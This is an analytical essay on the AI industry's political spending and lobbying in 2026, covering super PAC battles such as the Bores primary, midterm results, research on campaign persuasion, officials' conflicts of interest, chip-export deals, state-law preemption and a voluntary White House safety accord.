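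*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The group wants light regulation and preemption, meaning a federal rule that overrides state laws. Its supporters argue that 50 sets of rules would slow development and help China, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

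Journalists often call this OpenAI's super PAC. OpenAI says it has given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, and Brockman, the company's president, says he gave in a personal capacity.

Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards and opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws unless adequate federal protections replace them. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead it. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm, Public First Action, and that Amodei gave $1 million in May.

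According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Anthropic stipulated that Public First may not spend the company's money on elections. The donations can still help campaigns indirectly, because when Anthropic pays for a group's policy work, the group has more of its other donors' money left for campaigns. But critics who add the full $40 million to the cost of the midterms are counting money that bought no advertisements for candidates. The condition does not cover Amodei's $1 million, which was a separate, personal gift.

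Meta spends mainly on state elections, because states have passed most of the AI laws. Tallies of federal spending don't include this money. Jenkins reports that super PACs with money from Meta were ready to spend $65 million on state candidates in states such as California, Illinois and Texas. Meta also joined Google in a $10 million committee for California's legislative races. In Texas, a Meta-backed committee put more than $1.2 million into state primaries, including the one for comptroller, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

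AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats by election day, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). Other totals are higher because groups raise more than they spend and some of the money goes to non-profits. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the industry's donations to super PACs and dark money groups at over $180 million, and Musk alone gave more than twice that amount.

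White counts $50.2 million of the $79 million as helping Democrats and $28.8 million as helping Republicans. The Democratic lead comes from one Democratic primary in New York, which accounts for about $27 million; excluding that race, more of the money helped Republicans.

### The New York primary

Alex Bores, the Assembly member who complained about companies "messaging one thing", sponsored his state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025. When he ran for a safely Democratic seat in Congress, Leading the Future made him its main target, and groups that favour regulation defended him.

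On 23 June Bores finished a close second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 per cent of the vote. Leading the Future had defeated Bores, but Lasher promised to pursue the same AI regulation. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher told the AI companies in his victory speech that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

Published totals for spending on the race range from under $10 million to $27 million. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* gives a count from early June, before much of the money was spent. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* gives figures from the eve of the vote. Later counts differ mainly in which of Bores's supporters they include.

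| Count | Against Bores | For Bores | Who is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, early June | $4.17 million | $5.50 million | Three groups for him, one against |
| The New Republic, eve of primary | Over $7 million | $10 million | One group on each side |
| Jenkins, August | $8 million | Nearly $19 million | Three groups for him, one network against |
| Sledge, October | $21.3 million for both sides together | | Leading the Future and Public First only |
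| Stan, November | More than $8.1 million | About $15 million | Leading the Future and Public First only |

Most of these figures are consistent. Jenkins attributes $13 million of the support for Bores to Public First's Democratic super PAC. Adding about $8 million from Leading the Future gives roughly Sledge's total. The other $6 million or so in support came from smaller groups, such as You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Only Stan's figure of $15 million for Public First does not match, and the reason is unclear. The best summary is that groups spent about $8 million opposing Bores and $19 million supporting him.

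The side with more than twice the AI money lost, but this does not prove that the smaller sum was better spent. Lasher was the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, contributed $10 million to help him. Earlier in the race, each side had shown reporters a poll suggesting that its own advertisements were working. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* found that the two polls differed too much to show what effect the money was having.

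### Second thoughts before November

Brockman had lost enthusiasm for Leading the Future by the time of the primary. The group had said that he and his wife would give $50 million, half of it in 2026. In June he told OpenAI's staff in a Slack message that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" and felt terrible that the super PAC had "become so much of a distraction for people here". *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) summarises the newspaper reports that first made this public at the end of September.

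OpenAI employees had criticised the first gift as an attempt by their leaders to block regulation. In July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. That is less than a hundredth of what the Brockmans gave, but its organisers credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for Brockman's change of mind. It is unclear whether keeping $25 million counts as acting on a warning. The Brockmans had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, according to Tech Policy Press.

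In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, presented this as an admission, but Altman was criticising a method that OpenAI says it never used.

The super PACs had become more cautious too. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) reports that Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million in the primaries but only $8.5 million on the general election by late October. Sledge calculated that just 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. If that percentage applies to the two networks' combined total, they spent about $3 million on those races, less than a ninth of the cost of the Bores primary. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that the companies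 had underestimated how much people despised data centres and AI systems that nobody had asked for.

### The results in November

Democrats won both the House and the Senate. The competitive race that drew the most AI industry money was in South Carolina, where the Republican Darline Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Published figures for the industry's support of Graham range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. The counts must include different groups, because their dates don't explain the whole difference. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, gave $4.5 million four days before the election, yet the lowest figure is from the day after it.

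That lowest figure comes from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. By the morning after the vote, news organisations had called twelve of the competitive races in which cryptocurrency or AI super PACs had spent money, and the side they supported had lost nine. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

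Most of the money spent on losing sides had nothing to do with AI, though headlines about AI money backfiring drew on these numbers. More than $64 million of it was cryptocurrency money spent in one race, in Ohio, where Brown won a return to the Senate. White also counts money from AI groups that disagree with one another. In Colorado, for example, Public First's network spent $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans, who lost, a result Leading the Future probably would not consider a win.

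National politics explains much of the rest. Voters were angry about prices and the war with Iran, and Republicans lost Senate seats in states such as Kansas and Iowa that have little to do with the AI industry. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost. If candidates' views on AI had decided these races, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future, but both groups seem to have done badly.

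The super PACs' victories call for the same caution, because a donor can have an excellent record by giving to people who were going to win anyway. Fairshake announced that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future similarly spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

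Brown's two elections show that a single result proves little about the effect of campaign spending. In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry spent about $40 million in the Ohio race, Brown lost, and Fairshake took the credit. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million and he won. He had a different opponent the second time, and the national mood had shifted from favouring Republicans to favouring Democrats. Fairshake probably claimed too much credit for his defeat and received too much ridicule when he won.

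### Experiments on persuasion and turnout

Researchers avoid this problem with field experiments. They randomly choose which voters a campaign contacts, then survey both the contacted and uncontacted voters and compare their answers. Because the two groups are random, the national mood affects them equally.

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 earlier experiments and added nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election was zero. They estimated that personal contact in the last two months changed the choice of about one voter in 800. Campaigns could persuade people earlier in the year, but the effect had usually faded by election day. They could also persuade people when a candidate held unusually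 unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to find voters who would object to them.

Their result is weaker evidence against television ads, because few of the experiments tested them. Alan Gerber and colleagues tested them in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011). In the opening months of a campaign for governor of Texas, they randomised when and how heavily about $2 million of broadcast advertising ran in different media markets. The ads strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effects disappeared within weeks. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw, 2022) compares areas that saw more and less advertising between 2000 and 2018. It finds that ads changed results, but much more in elections for lower offices than for president.

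A likely explanation is that the party label already gives most general-election voters a good reason to choose a candidate. A Texas Republican can learn most of what he wants to know about Paxton from the label, so more advertising adds little. Advertising in Talarico's race passed $500 million, and the two sides' messages partly cancelled out.

Candidates in a primary share a party label, and voters know little about many of them. Kalla and Broockman did find persuasive effects in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, though from far fewer experiments. In *I'm Asking for Your Support* (2007), Kevin Arceneaux randomised door-to-door visits and phone calls for a candidate in a contested local primary, and both won over a sizeable share of voters. So the AI super PACs had good reason to spend most of their money in primaries. Cryptocurrency groups also did better in primaries. By White's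 count, $30.8 million of the $48.5 million they spent on competitive primaries and runoffs backed winners. This only suggests that the spending worked, since the groups may have picked strong candidates.

Turnout operations have a better record than late persuasion. In an experiment with about 30,000 registered voters in New Haven, Alan Gerber and Donald Green (2000) found that visits from canvassers raised turnout substantially, while phone calls had no effect. In *Aggregate Effects of Large-scale Campaigns on Voter Turnout*, Ryan Enos and Anthony Fowler (2018) estimated that the 2012 presidential campaigns raised turnout by seven to eight percentage points in the states they targeted most. But that estimate combines both parties' efforts, and a donor gains only from the difference between the two sides' effects, which is much smaller.

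This makes it less surprising that Musk's $200 million did not save Paxton. Money can introduce an unknown candidate or bring out supporters who might have stayed at home. It is much less effective at persuading people to vote against their party, or to vote for their party when they are angry with it.

### Owning the platform

The evidence that X changes people's opinions is better than the evidence that Musk's advertisements do. *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, by Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler, Philine Widmer and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2026), reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to one of X's two feeds for seven weeks. One feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. The other uses an algorithm to choose posts, including many from accounts the user doesn't follow.

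Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as inflation and immigration. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president. These effects are large by the standards of persuasion research.

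Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had shown people more conservative content and fewer posts from traditional news outlets, and users responded by following conservative activists. The researchers think the influence persisted because users kept following those accounts after they returned to the chronological feed.

But the experiment did not measure votes, and switching the algorithm on or off had no detectable effect on which party people identified with. It also does not show what Musk intended, since an algorithm that promotes whatever holds attention could favour conservative posts without being designed to. Only about a fifth of American adults use X, and the result may not apply to other platforms. When Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) moved more than 20,000 Facebook users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election, the users'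 political attitudes did not change measurably. But that study tested switching an algorithm off, which had little effect on X either.

Some researchers suspect more direct interference. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic (2024) found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138 per cent from about 13 July 2024, much faster than views of posts from comparable accounts. On that day, somebody tried to assassinate Trump, and Musk endorsed him. Greater public interest in Musk's opinions may explain part of the rise, but outsiders cannot inspect X's software closely enough to tell how much came from that interest and how much from changes to the software.

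Unlike a super PAC, a platform also gives its owner influence between elections. Musk can use X to promote a view of AI regulation at any time, at no extra cost, to an audience that includes most of the country's political journalists. On 12 September he used it to say that Amodei was right.

### Losing seats and keeping influence

White concludes that the midterms weakened the super PACs. She argues that much of their leverage in Congress came from legislators' fear of them, and that legislators now have much less to fear. Her best example is Brown. Senators saw Fairshake unseat him in 2024, but it has since spent even more and failed to prevent his return.

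The opposing view is that winning seats was never the main goal. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group and once worked on policy at Google, told Rogelberg that super PACs are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future tells legislators that it will target them if they push for AI regulation without the industry's input. Public First tells them that they will have allies. Both groups can send these messages even if most of their candidates lose.

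*The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) models an interest group that can reward a politician with a donation or threaten to give the money to an opponent. If the politician gives in to the threat, the group spends nothing, so the sums in public filings understate its influence. The model predicts that groups with a narrow interest will give mostly to candidates who are likely to win easily, and Chamon and Kaplan found this pattern in House elections from 1984 to 1990. Leading the Future's giving in November was close to this pattern.

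The cryptocurrency industry's experience provides some evidence that threats work. In 2025, after Fairshake's successes, Congress passed the Genius Act, a law on digital currencies that the industry badly wanted. Eighteen Democrats voted for it in the Senate and about a hundred in the House. Fear of Fairshake was surely not the only reason, since the President supported the bill and the industry lobbied hard, but at least some members very likely had Brown's defeat in mind.

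This approach may work less well for AI. Few voters follow digital currencies, so a legislator who gives way to the industry loses little. But voters do notice data centres, and on the night of the midterms they rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Bores told Jenkins that AI, unlike cryptocurrency, is a "broad issue" that affects virtually everyone. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also found no sign in the New York result that candidates would start to cower. In the autumn, Sledge noticed candidates competing to appear more supportive of regulation.

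But the public's dislike of AI does not always decide votes. Rogelberg cites a survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance, despite rising faster than any other. Researchers at the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, say most of the AI super PACs' advertisements do not mention AI. A legislator could therefore lose her seat over an AI bill without her voters hearing about it. That possibility makes the threat effective, and one bad year for Republicans does not remove it.

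The strength of a threat also depends on what the donor wants. Sledge points out that a few friends in Congress can be enough to stop regulation. In the Senate, 41 members can block most bills. Amodei needs Congress to pass a law, which takes 60 senators, a majority in the House and usually the President's signature, so his opponents have an easier job for the same money. But Leading the Future also needs a federal law, because blocking a federal safety bill would leave New York's and California's own rules in place. That makes Meta's decision to spend in state elections look shrewd.

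The leaders who want binding rules have hardly tested what their money can do. Groups that favour AI safety had spent nearly $28 million by June, about two-thirds of it on Bores. Musk, who agrees with Amodei about pacing, had spent 16 times as much by mid-October, without publicly setting any condition about AI. Amodei's $1 million is about what Musk gave every nine hours between July and mid-October. A donor as rich as they are could promise every legislator who sponsors a safety law the kind of defence that Bores had. That might not work, since Bores lost, but he came close against the favourite, and the winner took up his cause.

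## Posts, access and lobbying in government

Besides spending on elections to influence who makes the rules, tech owners can try to influence the officials already in office, which often costs much less. An owner who takes a government post can use its powers directly. One with access to the President can put his case to him in person. Companies hire lobbyists to press officials for or against particular measures. A business has structural power when officials avoid harming it because they need its investment, jobs or technology, whether or not it lobbies them.

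A person can hold a government post, have access to officials, or lobby without doing the other two. Huang has never run a government office, yet he has probably changed more AI policy than Musk did in four months inside the government.

### Musk and Sacks in office

Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Only Congress can create a federal department, so he renamed a White House technology unit and told it to modernise software and cut waste. Trump treated Musk as its head, but Musk was officially a senior adviser, and a White House official told a federal court that he had "no actual or formal authority to make government decisions himself". His power came from Trump's backing and from the DOGE staff who moved into agencies and took control of their computer systems. Within weeks they helped dismantle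 USAID, the foreign aid agency.

Musk was a special government employee, a category for outside experts who work for the government up to 130 days a year. They need no Senate confirmation and can keep their other jobs, but a criminal statute bars them from working on matters that affect their own finances. Musk's companies had billions of dollars in federal contracts. The White House said he would excuse himself if a conflict arose, which left him to judge whether one had.

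Musk, who had once spoken of cutting $2 trillion from federal spending, left DOGE at the end of May 2025. DOGE said at the time that it had saved $175 billion, but journalists had found large errors in its count. The federal workforce shrank by about 9 per cent that year, but total spending rose, because most of the money goes to programmes such as pensions and health care that only Congress can cut. The post gave Musk more power to close parts of the government than to shrink the budget. There is no public sign that he used the post to seek the kind of AI oversight he had begun to favour in 2014.

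Sacks had much more to do with AI. As AI and crypto czar, he helped write the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and its December order against state AI laws. Fortune (2025) reported that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency holdings when he took the job, at least $85 million of it his own. He also sold stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI. But he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public (2025).

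The law allows this if the appointing official judges an appointee's financial interest too small to affect their work and signs a waiver. The Lever quotes the White House counsel's waiver for Sacks of 5 March 2025, which covers "particular matters of general applicability" in the digital asset industry. He could shape rules for the whole industry but could not decide one company's contract. A later waiver covered AI. Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told Michigan Public that these were "sham ethics waivers". The distinction guards against favours to a single company, but it is poor protection in this case because someone with 400 stakes in an industry gains most from rules that help all of it.

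In September 2025 a group of lawmakers wrote to Sacks to ask whether he had exceeded his 130-day limit (Senator Warren's office, 2025). He stepped down on 26 March 2026, saying he had reached the limit, Reuters reported. He had been able to serve for 14 months because the days need not be consecutive (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). He still co-chairs the President's science council, of which Zuckerberg is a member. The council gives advice but does not make decisions.

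Sriram Krishnan, a former Andreessen Horowitz partner who had also shaped the Action Plan, left the White House at the end of June, planning to start an outside institution on AI policy (Constantin, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, 2026). In October Trump made Jay Clayton the new AI czar and put him in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and the public. Clayton is the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (NPR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026).

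The two investors had left their government posts by the summer, but Trump was still promising in late September not to restrict AI. Either they had persuaded him for good, or he had agreed with them all along, in which case their posts mattered less than their critics feared.

### What access gets

Trump's inaugural committee raised about $239 million, more than twice the record he set in 2017. Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million, and Altman gave $1 million of his own money. Musk, Zuckerberg, Pichai and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos sat in front of most of the future cabinet at the ceremony. Campaign Legal Center notes that Trump had dropped the customary limits on inaugural donations and calls his fundraising "an open invitation for corporate bribery".

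Some of these gifts, if they were meant as bribes, did not work. The Federal Trade Commission took Meta to trial in April 2025 to try to break it up, four months after Meta's gift, and the Justice Department kept asking a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser. A million dollars is also a trivial sum for these companies, and it may have bought little beyond a seat and a friendlier hearing.

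There is experimental evidence that donating to campaigns helps people get meetings with members of Congress and their senior staff. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members about a bill. All the people who would attend had donated to campaigns. The organisation told a randomly chosen group of offices this, and told the rest only that the visitors were constituents. About 19 per cent of the offices that knew about the donations offered a meeting with the member of Congress or a senior aide, compared with 5.5 per cent of the others. For meetings with the member or the chief of staff alone, the figures were 12.5 and 2.4 per cent.

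Those percentages come from only about twenty meetings, so the true ratio could be quite different from three or four to one. The experiment also measured who got a meeting, which does not necessarily change a vote. But the visitors were ordinary donors whom the offices had never met, and they had an organisation write on their behalf, which someone like Huang does not need.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Huang's company, Nvidia, designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell even that chip, and the company took a charge of about $4.5 billion. Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July, and a few days later Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. In August the company agreed to give the government 15 per cent of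 its revenue from those sales. Trump told reporters he had wanted 20 per cent and Huang had bargained him down. On 8 December Trump allowed sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip, in return for 25 per cent, but not of Nvidia's newest generation of chips.

Huang argues that Chinese companies will build an industry on Chinese chips if they cannot buy American ones, and that it is better to keep them dependent on American chips. Sacks took a similar view. Amodei thought the decision was crazy and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

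It is hard to say how much the meetings mattered. Trump likes deals that bring in revenue, and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the H20 decision was part of a bargain with China over rare-earth minerals. Still, Trump loosened the limits twice, each time in the direction Huang had requested in person. He first relaxed his own government's April decision, then a ban dating from Joe Biden's presidency. That may be a coincidence, but Trump's account of their haggling shows that Huang at least negotiated the price.

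The reversals are also relevant to the claim that no leader can slow down alone, because part of the competitive pressure that one executive describes as a fact of life results from another's lobbying. Each chip sale to China that Huang persuades Trump to allow makes it less likely that Amodei and Hassabis could agree between themselves to slow down, as Amodei had hoped in January.

### The campaign to override state AI laws

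Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so the states have written their own, and much of the industry has spent two years trying to stop them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's budget bill. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but everything in it must affect the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money for broadband.

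Republican governors and state attorneys general objected. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. Her state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because the measure's supporters, including Cruz, also voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed.

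Republican leaders tried again that autumn to override state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order to put pressure on the states. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, since that takes an act of Congress, a court ruling or a regulation that Congress has authorised. Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, and threatened states with laws on that list with the loss of some broadband money. He also told his advisers to recommend a federal law that would override state AI laws but spare those on child safety, which had been a point of dispute in the summer.

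By September 2026 the industry's allies in the Senate were offering federal safety rules in exchange for overriding state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override those laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiations had stalled and that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the election. At the end of November Congress had still not overridden the AI laws of California and New York.

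This is a poor result for an industry that has the support of the President and the chairman of the relevant committee. Its lobbyists have been much better at weakening bills than at getting them passed.

### What the companies said and what they lobbied for

Vice President JD Vance thinks the industry wants rules, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. Bores, who wrote New York's law, says companies publicly ask for rules but pay lobbyists and trade associations to oppose them. Companies' letters and testimony are better evidence of what they want than their federal disclosure forms, which have to list lobbying spending and the bills discussed but not which side the company took.

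California's SB 1047 is the clearest test of whether leaders who warn about AI risk can act on their warnings. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and they could have been sued if a model caused a catastrophe. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The moratorium proposed in 2025 is a useful second test because it would have removed state AI rules without replacing them with federal ones.

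| Company | Public position on regulation | SB 1047 (2024) | Overriding state laws (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023 | Opposed it | Asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws |
| Google | Pichai wrote in 2023 that AI was "too important not to regulate" | Objected by letter | Asked for federal law to override state rules |
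| Meta | Warned against rules that would hold back openly released models | Objected by letter | Lobbyists acting for it urged the Senate to pass the moratorium, the Financial Times reported |
| Anthropic | Wanted binding rules on safety testing and transparency | Asked for weaker enforcement, then leaned in favour | Opposed the moratorium |

OpenAI says it wants regulation to come from Congress. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, made that argument against California's SB 1047, and when two former employees accused the company of hypocrisy, it replied that they had mischaracterised its position. A single national rule would be easier to follow than fifty state ones. But when there is no federal bill to support, a California official could fairly treat opposition to the state's bill as support for no law at all.

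OpenAI has also changed its position on whether the government should approve powerful models before release. Altman proposed a licensing agency in 2023, but in May 2025 he told the Senate that requiring such approval would be "disastrous". The company has since moved back towards his original proposal. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, report that in September 2026 OpenAI was more supportive of the Senate Commerce Committee's talks than the other companies were. The draft from those talks would let the federal government block a model, which is close to what Altman asked for in 2023. It would also override state laws, so OpenAI's support could reflect a sincere wish for federal rules or a wish to be rid of state ones. OpenAI's response to a bill that bound it but left state laws in place would distinguish between these motives.

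Anthropic has a better but imperfect record. In July 2024 it asked California's legislators to drop a planned state agency from SB 1047 and to let the state penalise companies only after harm had occurred or was imminent. The bill's sponsor made many of the changes, and Amodei then wrote to Newsom that its benefits likely outweighed its costs. The following year Anthropic endorsed a milder California law, SB 53, which requires frontier companies to publish their safety plans. Amodei might reasonably reply that a bill needs to be workable before it is worth supporting, though nearly every lobbyist makes the same argument.

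The same thing happened to Bores's own bill. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm and fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. TechNet, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, opposed it. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, she had it rewritten along the lines of SB 53, without the ban and with a top fine of $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic then welcomed it, so it is true both that the companies supported the law and that the industry fought the version Bores wrote.

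His charge fits OpenAI best, at least from 2023 to 2025, and Google to a lesser degree. It fits Meta poorly because Zuckerberg never claimed to be frightened of AI, and his company lobbied for what he said he wanted.

### Whose preferences become law

The best-known attempt to measure unequal influence across many issues is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about proposed changes in federal policy. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middling incomes and people at the 90th percentile, counted how many of 43 powerful interest groups were for and against it, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

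The views of middle-income people predicted policy fairly well when considered alone. When Gilens and Page added the views of affluent people and the positions of interest groups to the same statistical model, the middle-income effect fell nearly to zero, at 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. A proposed policy change had an 18 per cent chance of adoption when one in five affluent people supported it and a 45 per cent chance when four in five did.

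Critics found less inequality in the same data. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), pointed out that majorities of the middle class and the affluent agreed on about 90 per cent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle class 47 per cent. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to show that Gilens and Page's model could make ordinary citizens look powerless even when they had influence, partly because the two groups' views are so closely correlated. Gilens and Page replied that agreement is only a coincidence for the middle class and gives them no power when the affluent want something else.

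The critics probably have the stronger argument about the size of the gap, but neither side's figures cover tech billionaires. Someone at the 90th percentile of income is a well-paid professional who earns far less than Musk, and surveys include too few billionaires to study.

Whichever side of the dispute is right, even policy changes with overwhelming support among the affluent failed more often than they passed. American government is strongly biased towards the status quo, which helps people who want no AI law and makes it harder for anyone, however rich, to get one passed.

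### Structural power

Those studies count only proposals that somebody thought worth putting in a survey. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the Yale political scientist Charles Lindblom considered the ones that never get that far. He argued that business has a privileged position because governments depend on its decisions. Officials can forbid a company to do something but cannot order it to invest. If a policy makes investment less attractive, companies invest less, people lose their jobs and voters punish the government. Officials can foresee this, so they drop the policy or never propose it, without anyone having to make a threat.

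The AI boom fits this description well. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 per cent of the American economy in the first half of 2025 but 92 per cent of its growth. The second figure overstates how much growth depended on this investment, since much of the equipment is imported and some of the money would have gone elsewhere. Even so, no president would want to risk losing the investment. In September 2026 Trump made the industry's threat to relocate on its behalf. With its leaders standing behind him, he told reporters that if opposition to data centres continued, "they'll be forced to go overseas or other locations", as the Associated Press reported.

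Structural power is hard to prove, because a president who defers to an industry may simply like it, as Trump plainly likes this one. The theory is most useful for what it implies about leaders who want to be regulated. Amodei can stop lobbying and donating, but the government would still need the investment. His own company's growth is part of the reason officials hesitate to do what he asks.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist now at Oxford, found that business does best on technical matters that voters ignore, and loses much of its advantage once they pay attention. AI is no longer a matter that voters ignore. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-September 2026, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits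 Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

A company's influence over government also depends on whether it can leave. Culpepper and Raphael Reinke (2014) compared the British and American bank rescues of 2008. The British government could not make HSBC take part in its plan, because the bank earned most of its money abroad. The American government could press even its healthiest banks to accept public money, because their business depended on the American market and its regulators. Frontier AI companies look more like the American banks. Their chips, investors and best customers are mostly in the United States, and Washington controls where the chips can go, so the government has more power over these companies than its deference suggests.

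### The White House accord

That was the background to the lunch of 29 September. The accord that came out of it has seven signatures, those of Trump, Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Pichai and Zuckerberg. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should establish when they train and deploy frontier models:

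1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

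The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

The accord creates no legal requirements and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. When a reporter asked why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He spoke of naming about ten people to oversee it. In principle, the Federal Trade Commission could bring a claim for deceiving consumers against a company that promises audits and skips them, but Trump appoints the commission's leaders.

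The Associated Press pointed out that some of the companies were already doing some of this. None of the four steps limits how fast a company may train its next model. The plan that Amodei had published 17 days earlier included a limit on the rate of progress and a stricter form of outside evaluation than the accord does.

On the same day, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, tried to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Frontier companies would have to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority. He said he would prefer a role for "independent judges", and that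 federal standards must also deal with the "patchwork of state laws".

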